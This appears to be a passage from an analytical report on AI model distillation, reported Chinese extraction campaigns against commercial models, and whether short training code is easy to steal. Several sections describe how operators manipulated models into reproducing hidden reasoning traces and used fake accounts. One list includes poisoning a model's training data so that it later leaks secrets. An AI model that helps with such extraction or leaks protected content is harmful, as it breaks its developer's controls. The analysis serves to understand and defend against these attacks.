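The samples were not expensive either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, or 5,000 per sample. At $10 per million tokens, the samples would cost $40,000. Even if somebody knew how to recover the exact weights of a trillion-weight model, doing so would take about 250 times as much text.

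In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised the model's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Adding the word "Wait" to the model's reasoning to keep it from finishing early raised the score to 56.7%, compared with Gemini's 60.0%.

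The figure of 1,000 is a little misleading, because the researchers first collected Gemini's traces for 59,029 questions. They dropped badly formatted examples and questions that Qwen models could already solve, then picked a varied set that favoured long traces. The selection mattered, since training on 1,000 random examples gave only 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%. Correctness mattered less. Only 53.6% of the chosen solutions were right by the researchers' own grading, and they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn how to reason.

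A third study, *“Yes, My LoRD.” Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), used fewer than 100 queries per task. Its method, LoRD, has the student write two answers of its own to each question. As training moves the student towards the teacher's answer, one of these two usually gains more probability than the other. LoRD treats that one as the better answer and reinforces it. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the teacher and 64 questions, a Llama model with 8 billion weights improved from 62.2% to 78.5% on PIQA, a test of practical common sense. Plain imitation of the same answers reached 76.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the new method.

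The 64 examples probably taught the student little about the physical world. More likely, it could already answer most of the questions and learned what kind of answer the test required. By contrast, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, its score rose only from 39.1% to 40.8%, which is well within the variation between runs.

The table compares these results by the share of the gap closed, which is the student's improvement divided by the original distance between student and teacher.

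| Teacher and student | Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to LLaMA 13B, general conversations | Natural Questions | 20 | 15 | 31 | −45% |
| ChatGPT to LLaMA 13B, about 6,000 similar questions | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo to Llama 3 8B, 64 queries | PIQA | 62.2 | 78.5 | 82.8 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to Qwen2.5-32B, 1,000 traces | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70% |
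| DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen2.5-32B, 800,000 samples | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
| The same | MATH-500 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 77% |
| The same | GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58% |

The "before" scores for the R1 student are approximate because Muennighoff and colleagues measured them on Qwen's own fine-tuned version, whereas DeepSeek started from the base model. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer would have raised the s1 result by 10% of the gap.

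### What the student already knew

All these students had already trained on enormous amounts of text, which probably explains why so few examples can improve them so much. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a base model has already seen much reasoning during its first training, and that the 1,000 traces merely activate an ability it already has. Their experiment doesn't prove this, but it seems unlikely that a model could learn competition mathematics from 1,000 solutions alone, especially when nearly half of them are wrong.

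The scores of DeepSeek's six students support the idea, since all six trained on the same samples. On AIME 2024, the Qwen student with 7 billion weights scored 55.5%, while the Llama student with 8 billion scored 50.4%. The Qwen student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, also beating the Llama student with 70 billion, which scored 70.0%. Size helps, but Qwen's base models seem to have been better prepared for mathematics.

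A base model may already have been trained on another model's answers by accident. DeepSeek reports that the web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it had not deliberately added any. Qwen's training data could have had the same problem, so DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning experiment on a Qwen mathematics model released before the first reasoning model. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own fine-tuned version. A base model can therefore learn to reason without having seen a reasoning model's traces.

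Distillation is therefore cheap only for a thief who already has a good base model. Anyone can download one, but it will usually be weaker than the secret base model behind a leading commercial product.

### Could distillation reproduce a frontier model?

The results so far are for particular tests. The argument that a thief could use distillation to reproduce a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in the world, needs three further premises:

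1. The thief can ask questions that cover everything the teacher can do.
2. The student has enough capacity to learn it all.
3. The teacher's answers pass on the skills it acquired through reinforcement learning.

If all three hold, the student should end up about as good as the teacher. A company that wants to overtake the teacher's developer also needs the student to surpass the teacher.

#### Covering everything the teacher can do

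This is probably the weakest premise. A student model improves most on the kinds of questions it was trained on, and a frontier model can handle far more kinds than anyone has thought to ask. Lambert says typical fine-tuning sets have about a million prompts, and he considers finding good prompts the hardest part of the work today. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged", with the largest gains in areas where a developer has no training pipeline of its own.

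*Gym-Anything* (2026) tested how the number of applications and tasks used in training affects models that operate ordinary software. The researchers distilled a model with 2 billion weights on tasks from 50, 100 and 200 applications, and on a quarter, half and all of the available tasks. From the results, they expected that still more applications and tasks would give a stronger model.

Training on one skill can also damage others. LLaMA's factual knowledge, for instance, got worse as its conversation improved. *ReAD* (2026) looks for such side effects by distilling a student towards one capability at a time, with budgets such as 20, 80 and 150 million tokens, and then testing the student on every capability in the paper's set. Mixing the skills in one dataset should reduce the damage, but this requires data for every skill the thief wants to keep.

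*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student with the same main score as its teacher may still lack abilities that the test doesn't measure. For example, if a student matches its teacher on programming problems but has never seen the teacher decline to delete a customer's database, the programming score won't show whether the student would also decline. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) recommends testing coding agents on software projects that aren't in the training data, because two records of the same repair can share the solution.

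Even in DeepSeek's results, the student closed 86% of the gap on competition mathematics but only 58% on advanced science questions, which depend more on knowledge. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models also often do worse than the full versions on tasks that involve recalling a lot of facts. OpenAI distills those models with complete access to the teacher, so an outsider should expect to do no better.

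#### Having enough capacity

Small students lose much of their teacher's ability. DeepSeek's Qwen students scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 with 1.5 billion weights, 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad set of abilities.

A stronger teacher isn't always better. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. As the teachers improved, the students at first improved too, then stopped and eventually got worse, because the better teachers were harder for them to imitate. The researchers call this the capacity gap. It depends on both the size of each model and how well it can learn. Similarly, Lambert reports that the developers of the leading fully open reasoning datasets have had trouble switching to the strongest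 teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected.

A rich thief can avoid this problem by using a larger student, but then has to pay to train and run it. Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training does just as well as distillation once there is enough data and computing power, and that larger students need more of both to reach that point. Below that point, distillation is worthwhile if the teacher already exists, as it always does for a thief. These findings are only a rough guide to fine-tuning on answers, because they come from first-stage training on web text with the teacher's full probabilities, which outsiders can't normally get.

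So the second premise can be true, but mainly for a company that could already build a large model of its own.

#### Passing on skills learned by trial and error

Much of a modern model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. R1 learned to reason this way, and the students trained on its answers acquired most of the skill by imitation alone. In mathematics, then, training on a model's answers seems to transfer ability gained through reinforcement learning. The students did better than a similar model that had to discover R1's methods by itself, because they could copy them.

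Long tasks are harder to learn by imitation. The student trains only on the teacher's attempts, which seldom contain the mistakes the student makes. Suppose the student has a 2% chance at each step of making a mistake that its teacher never made. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. After such a mistake, the student faces a situation its training data doesn't cover. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model practises recovering from its own errors.

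*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines the two approaches. During training, the student can consult a stronger model through its ordinary replies, and then learns from a comparison between its own attempts and that advice. On a set of agent tasks, without the adviser, the versions scored as follows:

- The full method scored 59.8.
- A student that imitated the replies it had received scored 55.4.
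- A student that learned from its own successes, with no adviser at all, scored 52.1.
- A student that could ask for advice during reinforcement learning but had no distillation step scored 47.5.

Even plain imitation of a teacher was better here than having no teacher. But the full method beat learning alone by under 8 points, much less than the 26-point gap between DeepSeek's distilled student and the one it trained by reinforcement learning. The last result suggests that a student can come to depend on advice without learning from it. The skills carried over to other work, and on one outside benchmark the student with 9 billion weights scored 30.3, compared with 30.6 for a model with 35 billion.

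*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, similarly explains that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Lambert agrees, and thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers do more of this later training. He expects distillation to be most useful when a company enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of worked solutions.

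A thief can therefore copy the results of reinforcement learning fairly well where the traces are available and the tasks are short. For long tasks, they will probably need their own practice environments, ways to check success and a lot of computing power, none of which comes with the teacher's answers.

#### Surpassing the teacher

A copy can be better than the original. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, some student models predicted text better than their teachers did. A distiller can also filter out a teacher's mistakes when the right answers are known. If the teacher solves 80% of a set of problems, the distiller can train the student only on those correct solutions. But the discarded problems are the hardest ones, and the student gets no help with them.

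Using more compute to answer each question can also make up for a weaker model. When DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student answered each AIME question 64 times and its most common answer was used, it scored 83.3%, above R1's 79.8% for a single attempt. R1 scored 86.7% when its most common answer was used too.

The more important route is further training. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its distilled models to show what distillation could do alone, and expected that adding it would improve them substantially. Once a student learns from its own attempts, the teacher's ability no longer limits it. But the teacher's answers also stop helping much, and the student's developer has to find the next improvements the same way as everyone else. DeepSeek concluded that real advances may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

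People disagree about how closely distilled models match the originals. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 claimed that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cybersecurity abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Even if he is right, a finished product combines a base model, distilled data and a lot of other training, so its score doesn't show how much distillation contributed.

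Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much distillation contributes to a student model's performance. On MATH, distilling R1 gave a student results that would otherwise have taken orders of magnitude more computing in the first stage of training. On GPQA the difference was only several-fold. Epoch AI thinks a several-fold difference is also plausible for broad ability, though it calls the evidence patchy. It doubts that distillation could make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. Frontier developers could also prevent outsiders from distilling their strongest models by keeping them private or offering them only to selected customers.

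## Reported extraction campaigns against commercial models

American AI companies and officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling commercial models without permission, on a far larger scale than any of these experiments. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made the accusation as early as January 2025, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Most of the detail dates from 2026. In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model but didn't name a culprit. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes the campaign as a massive cloning attempt.

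### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

The most detailed public evidence comes from Claude's developer, Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

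Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other AI firms had seen on their own platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is fairly strong evidence of who sent the requests, but Anthropic published none of the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it.

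The purpose of the requests is harder to establish. The industry brief *Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) says that every method it describes also has harmless uses, which makes distillation difficult to detect. Anthropic argues that one prompt means little, but that tens of thousands of variations on it from coordinated accounts are hard to explain as ordinary use. That seems right, although not all of the activity was imitation. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

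A later figure of about 190 million exchanges goes back to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). It is the sum of separate counts for five companies:

| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
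| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
| **Total** | **About 16.6 million** | **About 190 million** | |

Each count is a minimum, and the counts cover such different periods that their total can't be read as a rate. DeepSeek's count is a twelfth of Alibaba's but covers only two weeks. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 1.6 million for Alibaba. The total also leaves out data that companies bought second-hand. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations bought from vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company.

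However, many of the 190 million exchanges probably never became training examples. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as coming from their own models. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in ten days, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the results. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build practice environments for reinforcement learning and do research on model architecture. This help could be very valuable, but it is more like engineering work than copying a model.

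OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a much smaller campaign with a more specific target. Since early July, the operators had tried to extract "protected reasoning", meaning the reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from customers. They manipulated the models into reproducing the hidden text, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts.

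OpenAI linked a core part of this activity to Moonshot but gave no hard evidence for the link, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had described Moonshot extracting hidden reasoning from Claude, which makes OpenAI's claim more believable. But both companies compete with Moonshot, and Anthropic argues in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported.

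### The US government's advisory

In its memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House alleged a deliberate campaign by China that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, then Anthropic's best publicly available model, to develop Kimi K3. He wrote only that "we have information" to this effect, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026).

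The fullest government account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory of 8 September 2026 from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The advisory alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Its sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills these companies targeted but don't explain how the agencies know, though the agencies may well have intelligence that they can't publish.

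The list for DeepSeek has a problem with dates. It names twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the twelve came out later. Updated versions of R1 and V3 explain some of them:

| Models on the list | Available from | Earliest DeepSeek version that could have used them |
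|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | February to April 2025 | R1's update of 28 May 2025, or in Claude's case possibly V3's update of March |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | In practice, V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | July and August 2025 | V3.1 at the very earliest, more plausibly V3.2 |
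| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not exact product names. They may refer to the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

Even if "V3" includes everything up to V3.2, the list doesn't fit the advisory's period, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 didn't exist in mid-2025. GPT-5 also couldn't have contributed to R1, because it came out more than two months after R1's update. The agencies may have taken a list of every model that DeepSeek's accounts had queried and attached it to DeepSeek's two best-known products. That would be a careless mistake, but it wouldn't rule out distillation. Still, the list can't show what went into the original R1, released in January 2025.

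The list for Moonshot is odd for a different reason: it includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released that model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may run it and train on its answers. This suggests that the agencies listed the models Moonshot used without separating permitted uses from forbidden ones.

The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The price of the queries can't have made much difference. At $10 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000, less than 2% of the published figure. The objection is stronger if it refers to what American companies spent developing the teacher models, but no company includes its competitors' research in the cost of a training run.

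### How the accused have replied

Moonshot has denied that K3 is a distilled copy. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), a Chinese business news report, quotes Huang Zhenxin, head of Moonshot's enterprise business, as saying on 21 July that K3's improvement came mainly from original changes to its architecture. The company says these changes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. Huang also credited a new optimiser, which he said achieves with 20 trillion tokens of training data what would normally take 40 trillion.

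Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, joked in reply to Kratsios that Moonshot must have set a Guinness world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported the reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. The dates are good evidence against K3 being simply a copy of Fable, because nobody could train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch in that time. But two weeks is long enough to collect some of Fable's answers and use them in a last round of fine-tuning. Moonshot could also have used answers from older Claude models, which Anthropic says Moonshot was collecting from May.

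DeepSeek has said that it picked up OpenAI's answers by accident from web pages, but that explanation is about the original R1 and doesn't cover the exchanges that Anthropic counted in 2026.

The Chinese government rejected the advisory the day after it came out. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. The American agencies also accept that distillation is generally legitimate. They object to its covert use against companies that forbid it, and the ministry's description doesn't address that objection.

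### How much the distilled data contributed

The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' model development, rather than a supplement to it. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But sending many queries and carefully avoiding detection show only that a company wanted the data, and don't show that the data made its models good. A company could send a hundred million queries and still learn little new.

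The volumes are large enough to matter. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples to distil R1 into its smaller models. Alibaba's three-month total is about 190 times that, and at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day it could have collected 800,000 in under seven hours. In ten days, Zhipu put 770,609 exchanges through its tool for cleaning reasoning traces, almost as many as the samples DeepSeek used. OpenAI's 16,000 requests are far fewer, but 1,000 well-chosen traces produced a large gain in the s1 experiment. If even a small share of the requests succeeded, the results could have been useful for a narrow purpose.

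These comparisons are not a reliable way to estimate a gain in capability, for three reasons. First, an exchange is usually less than a complete example. When a model works as an agent, each action can be a separate exchange, so if a coding task takes 50 exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million would amount to about 3 million tasks. Second, the students in the experiments started far behind their teachers and had a lot to gain from a few examples, whereas Kimi and Qwen were already strong models in 2026. Third, the experiments measured single skills such as mathematics, while a company that wants a general product has to collect data for all the skills the product needs.

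The share of training data is also a poor measure of how much distillation contributed to a model, because a few examples late in training can change a model's behaviour far more than the same amount of text at the start. At 1,000 tokens each, 190 million exchanges would contain 190 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what even the tiny SmolLM2-135M was trained on. Concluding from this that distillation must be a minor ingredient would be as weak as the advisory's inference.

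Anthropic says that distillation gave significant improvements in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't report the scores. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better at coding and defensive security than students trained on summaries. This explains why distillers try so hard to get the hidden traces, but it doesn't show how much the traces improved Kimi or Qwen.

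Independent opinion is mostly sceptical of the strongest claims. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers complained of a lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. 李 reports that even Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI and strongly criticised K3's release, accepted that distillation alone couldn't explain its performance. Just Security is less sceptical, and considers it clear that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". These views are compatible, since distillation could have helped meaningfully without being the main reason for these models' performance.

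The best available estimate is a rough one from Epoch AI, which puts the saving in computing at several-fold. Nobody has measured the effect for K3 or any other model in the advisory. A saving of that size would be a very large advantage for a company that struggles to buy chips.

The best way to settle the question would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the two. Only the accused companies could easily do this, and they have little reason to publish the results. Internal records of a training run would be the next best evidence, especially if they showed that a company had given up on teaching its model a skill until it obtained another model's answers.

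Outsiders may get a cruder test if distillers lose most of their supply of data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence that new defences have cut the amount distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If the advisory is right, models that these companies train from now on should fall further behind. If distillation is a supplement, the effect should be small and mostly limited to skills the campaigns targeted, such as coding. The results would be hard to interpret, because companies can use saved data, buy conversations from resellers or move to another provider, and their access to chips may change at the same time.

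### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

Both sides agree that distillation is common. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* quotes a memo to Congress in which OpenAI accepts that distillation has legitimate uses but says it forbids customers to build "imitation frontier AI models". The industry therefore treats distillation as acceptable only with permission. Google goes further and calls the practice intellectual property theft.

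Critics object to such accusations from companies that trained their own models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) asks where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. The comparison is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't settle whether a distiller broke the law.

If theft means obtaining a secret by improper means, collecting Claude's ordinary answers through fake accounts isn't theft, though it breaks a contract and may be fraud. The same is true of a technique Anthropic described in February, in which DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer, because Claude wrote something new and didn't reveal a hidden trace. Anthropic's September report accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of recovering the actual traces that its API withholds, and OpenAI describes the same goal.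 If those accounts are accurate, recovering those traces is the part of the campaigns that best fits the word "theft". Anthropic also says resellers used stolen credit cards and login details, which is theft in the everyday sense, but from the owners of those cards and accounts.

The accusers have so far relied more on bans than on lawsuits. Anthropic's February post lists better detection, stricter account checks and sharing information with other companies, but doesn't mention suing. One likely reason is that the legal grounds are weak, as Sokhansanj explained. A lawsuit would also mean giving a court the evidence behind the attributions, and a claim for damages would raise the question of how much the copied answers were worth.

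Congress has considered a more specific remedy. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April 2026. The bill calls unauthorised "acquisition of model capabilities" by certain foreign entities a national security threat and would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. This would avoid the argument over whether an answer can be a trade secret, because the wrong would be acquiring the capability. But officials would have to show that a company had acquired a capability, and a count of its queries wouldn't be enough.

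A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes these measures as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation" and attributes them to American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. The motive is plausible, and Anthropic openly makes the link to export controls. The September advisory recommends that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but it imposes no penalties.

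## The argument that short training code is easy to steal

Copying a commercial model through its answers takes many queries, which the provider can count, but someone who works for the developer may not need to send any. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was talking about Chinese industrial espionage, according to the transcript, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was sure people were trying to steal these secrets, thought they might be succeeding, and wanted more help from the US government to stop them.

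Amodei gave no example and didn't explain the figure, but it is plausible. He said in the same talk that training costs were heading towards $10 billion per model. If a company plans to spend $1 billion on a training run, a technique that gives the same result with 10% less computing saves it $100 million. He could also have meant the cost of finding the technique, because a company may run hundreds of failed experiments before it arrives at a few useful lines.

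Getting from this remark to the conclusion that short training code is easy to steal takes four premises:

1. Some valuable insights are short.
2. Short insights can leave through channels that are too narrow for weights.
3. Many people at the developer have to know them.
4. The developer is unlikely to notice the loss.

If a secret is short and can leave through almost any channel, a single disloyal or careless employee can leak it. The more people who know it, the more chances a thief has, and poor detection means the thief runs little risk.

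### How short a valuable technique can be

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for instance by making them cheaper to train. The definition covers ideas and the code that implements them, but not weights, raw datasets or general knowledge that is already public.

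Outsiders don't know what a developer's current secrets look like, so published techniques are the best guide to how short one can be. Perhaps the shortest is the trick that Muennighoff and colleagues used to make their s1 model reason for longer:

```
when the model tries to end its reasoning:
    if it has tried fewer than n times:
        write "Wait" instead and let it continue
```

With this trick, the model solved two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. The trick changes how people run the model rather than how they train it, but RAND's definition includes such techniques.

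Another example, from RAND's own list, saves memory during training. To calculate gradients, the software needs the intermediate results of every layer, and storing them all can fill a chip's memory. Tianqi Chen and colleagues suggested in 2016 that it could throw most of them away and calculate them again later:

```
forward pass:
    save the results of every 10th layer and discard the rest
backward pass, for each block of 10 layers, last block first:
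    recalculate the block's results from the nearest saved ones
    calculate the gradients, then discard the results
```

In a network with 100 layers, the memory has to hold about 20 sets of results at a time, 10 saved and 10 recalculated, instead of 100. But the software has to run most layers forward twice. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so this adds roughly a third to the total. A developer who was short of memory could train a much larger model on the same chips.

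The closest match to Amodei's description may be Muon, an optimiser that the researcher Keller Jordan introduced in October 2024. For a weight matrix W with gradient G, its core is:

```
M = 0.95 * M + G
X = M / size(M)
repeat 5 times:
    A = X * transpose(X)
    X = 3.4445 * X - 4.7750 * A * X + 2.0315 * A * A * X
W = W - learning_rate * X
```

M is a running total of recent gradients, and the loop evens out its strength in different directions. Suppose M has strength 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A simple optimiser would move the weights ten times as far in the first direction. After five rounds of the loop, both strengths are about 0.7, so the weights move about equally far in both directions.

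Jordan tested the Muon optimiser in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Muon cut the record by about a fifth, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Its benefit for large models is less clear. Moonshot's Huang Zhenxin credits a new optimiser with halving the training data that Kimi K3 needed. But when Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared carefully tuned optimisers in 2025, the speed-up from the best ones, including Muon, fell from about 1.4 times for a model with 100 million weights to 1.1 times for one with 1.2 billion. If a speed-up of 1.1 times held for a billion-dollar training run, it would save about $91 million.

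Not all know-how is this compact. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a complete custom training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Much of the recipe for SmolLM2, such as the filtering of web pages, was of this kind. Someone who memorised its peak learning rate of 0.003 would still know very little about how to build the model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their main example is the transformer's attention mechanism, which someone could explain at a party. They base this judgement on well-known ideas, which are probably simpler than average because simple ideas spread more easily. But the argument holds if only some valuable insights are short, and Muon alone comes close to proving that some are. This doesn't mean that a developer's training code as a whole is short.

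### What fits through a narrow channel

A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. At 1 megabit per second, sending it takes

(10¹² × 16 bits) / (10⁶ bits per second) = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days

Thirty lines of code at 65 characters each take up about 2 kilobytes, which the same connection can transfer in a sixtieth of a second. The table compares these with two intermediate cases. The last column shows how long a person would take to read the material aloud at 900 characters per minute, counting each byte as a character.

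| Material | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second | Time to read aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 lines of code | 2 kilobytes | 0.016 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Training pipeline of 50,000 lines | 3.3 megabytes | 26 seconds | 60 hours |
| 2,000 pages of plain text | 6 megabytes | 48 seconds | 111 hours |
| A trillion weights | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 4,200 years |

Short training code is far smaller than the weights, but so is the long pipeline. At 50,000 lines, it is about 600,000 times smaller than the weights and would fit in an email attachment. Anyone who can copy files can take it almost as easily as 30 lines. The long pipeline is therefore a useful counterexample only for theft that depends on people, such as memorizing the code or describing it aloud.

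The 185-day figure also assumes that the developer limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second. Sending the weights over an ordinary office connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. They would also fit on a portable drive, even without compression. Size protects weights only if the developer keeps them on a few well-guarded servers. Mistral lost that protection when it gave model files to an early customer, whose employee leaked them.

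Developers can't lock up insights on a few servers in the same way, because researchers need to read them, discuss them and write them down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a brief conversation and a glimpse of a screen as channels wide enough for some insights. They list 44 attack vectors, meaning ways for an adversary to get hold of an insight. Of these, 38 come from an earlier RAND report on protecting weights and six are new:

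- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- learning from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets

All but the last of these depend on what people know, say or display. An overheard conversation could be enough to convey the idea behind Muon, but it would be of little use for stealing 2 terabytes of weights, except as a step towards getting a password.

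Some of these methods work well in practice. The RAND report cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking at screens and desks. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also recovered intelligible speech from video of a crisp packet, which vibrated slightly as someone spoke nearby. Neither experiment involved AI secrets, and a stranger who sees a screen for a few seconds may not recognise which five lines matter, though an insider would.

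### How many people have to know

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an insight's security depends on access to it, its size, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can detect it from a product's behavior. They say its value to a thief depends on how well it transfers to other models and how long it stays useful.

The number of people with access matters a great deal. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance per year of passing it on, deliberately or by accident, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak within a year is then

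1 − 0.99ⁿ

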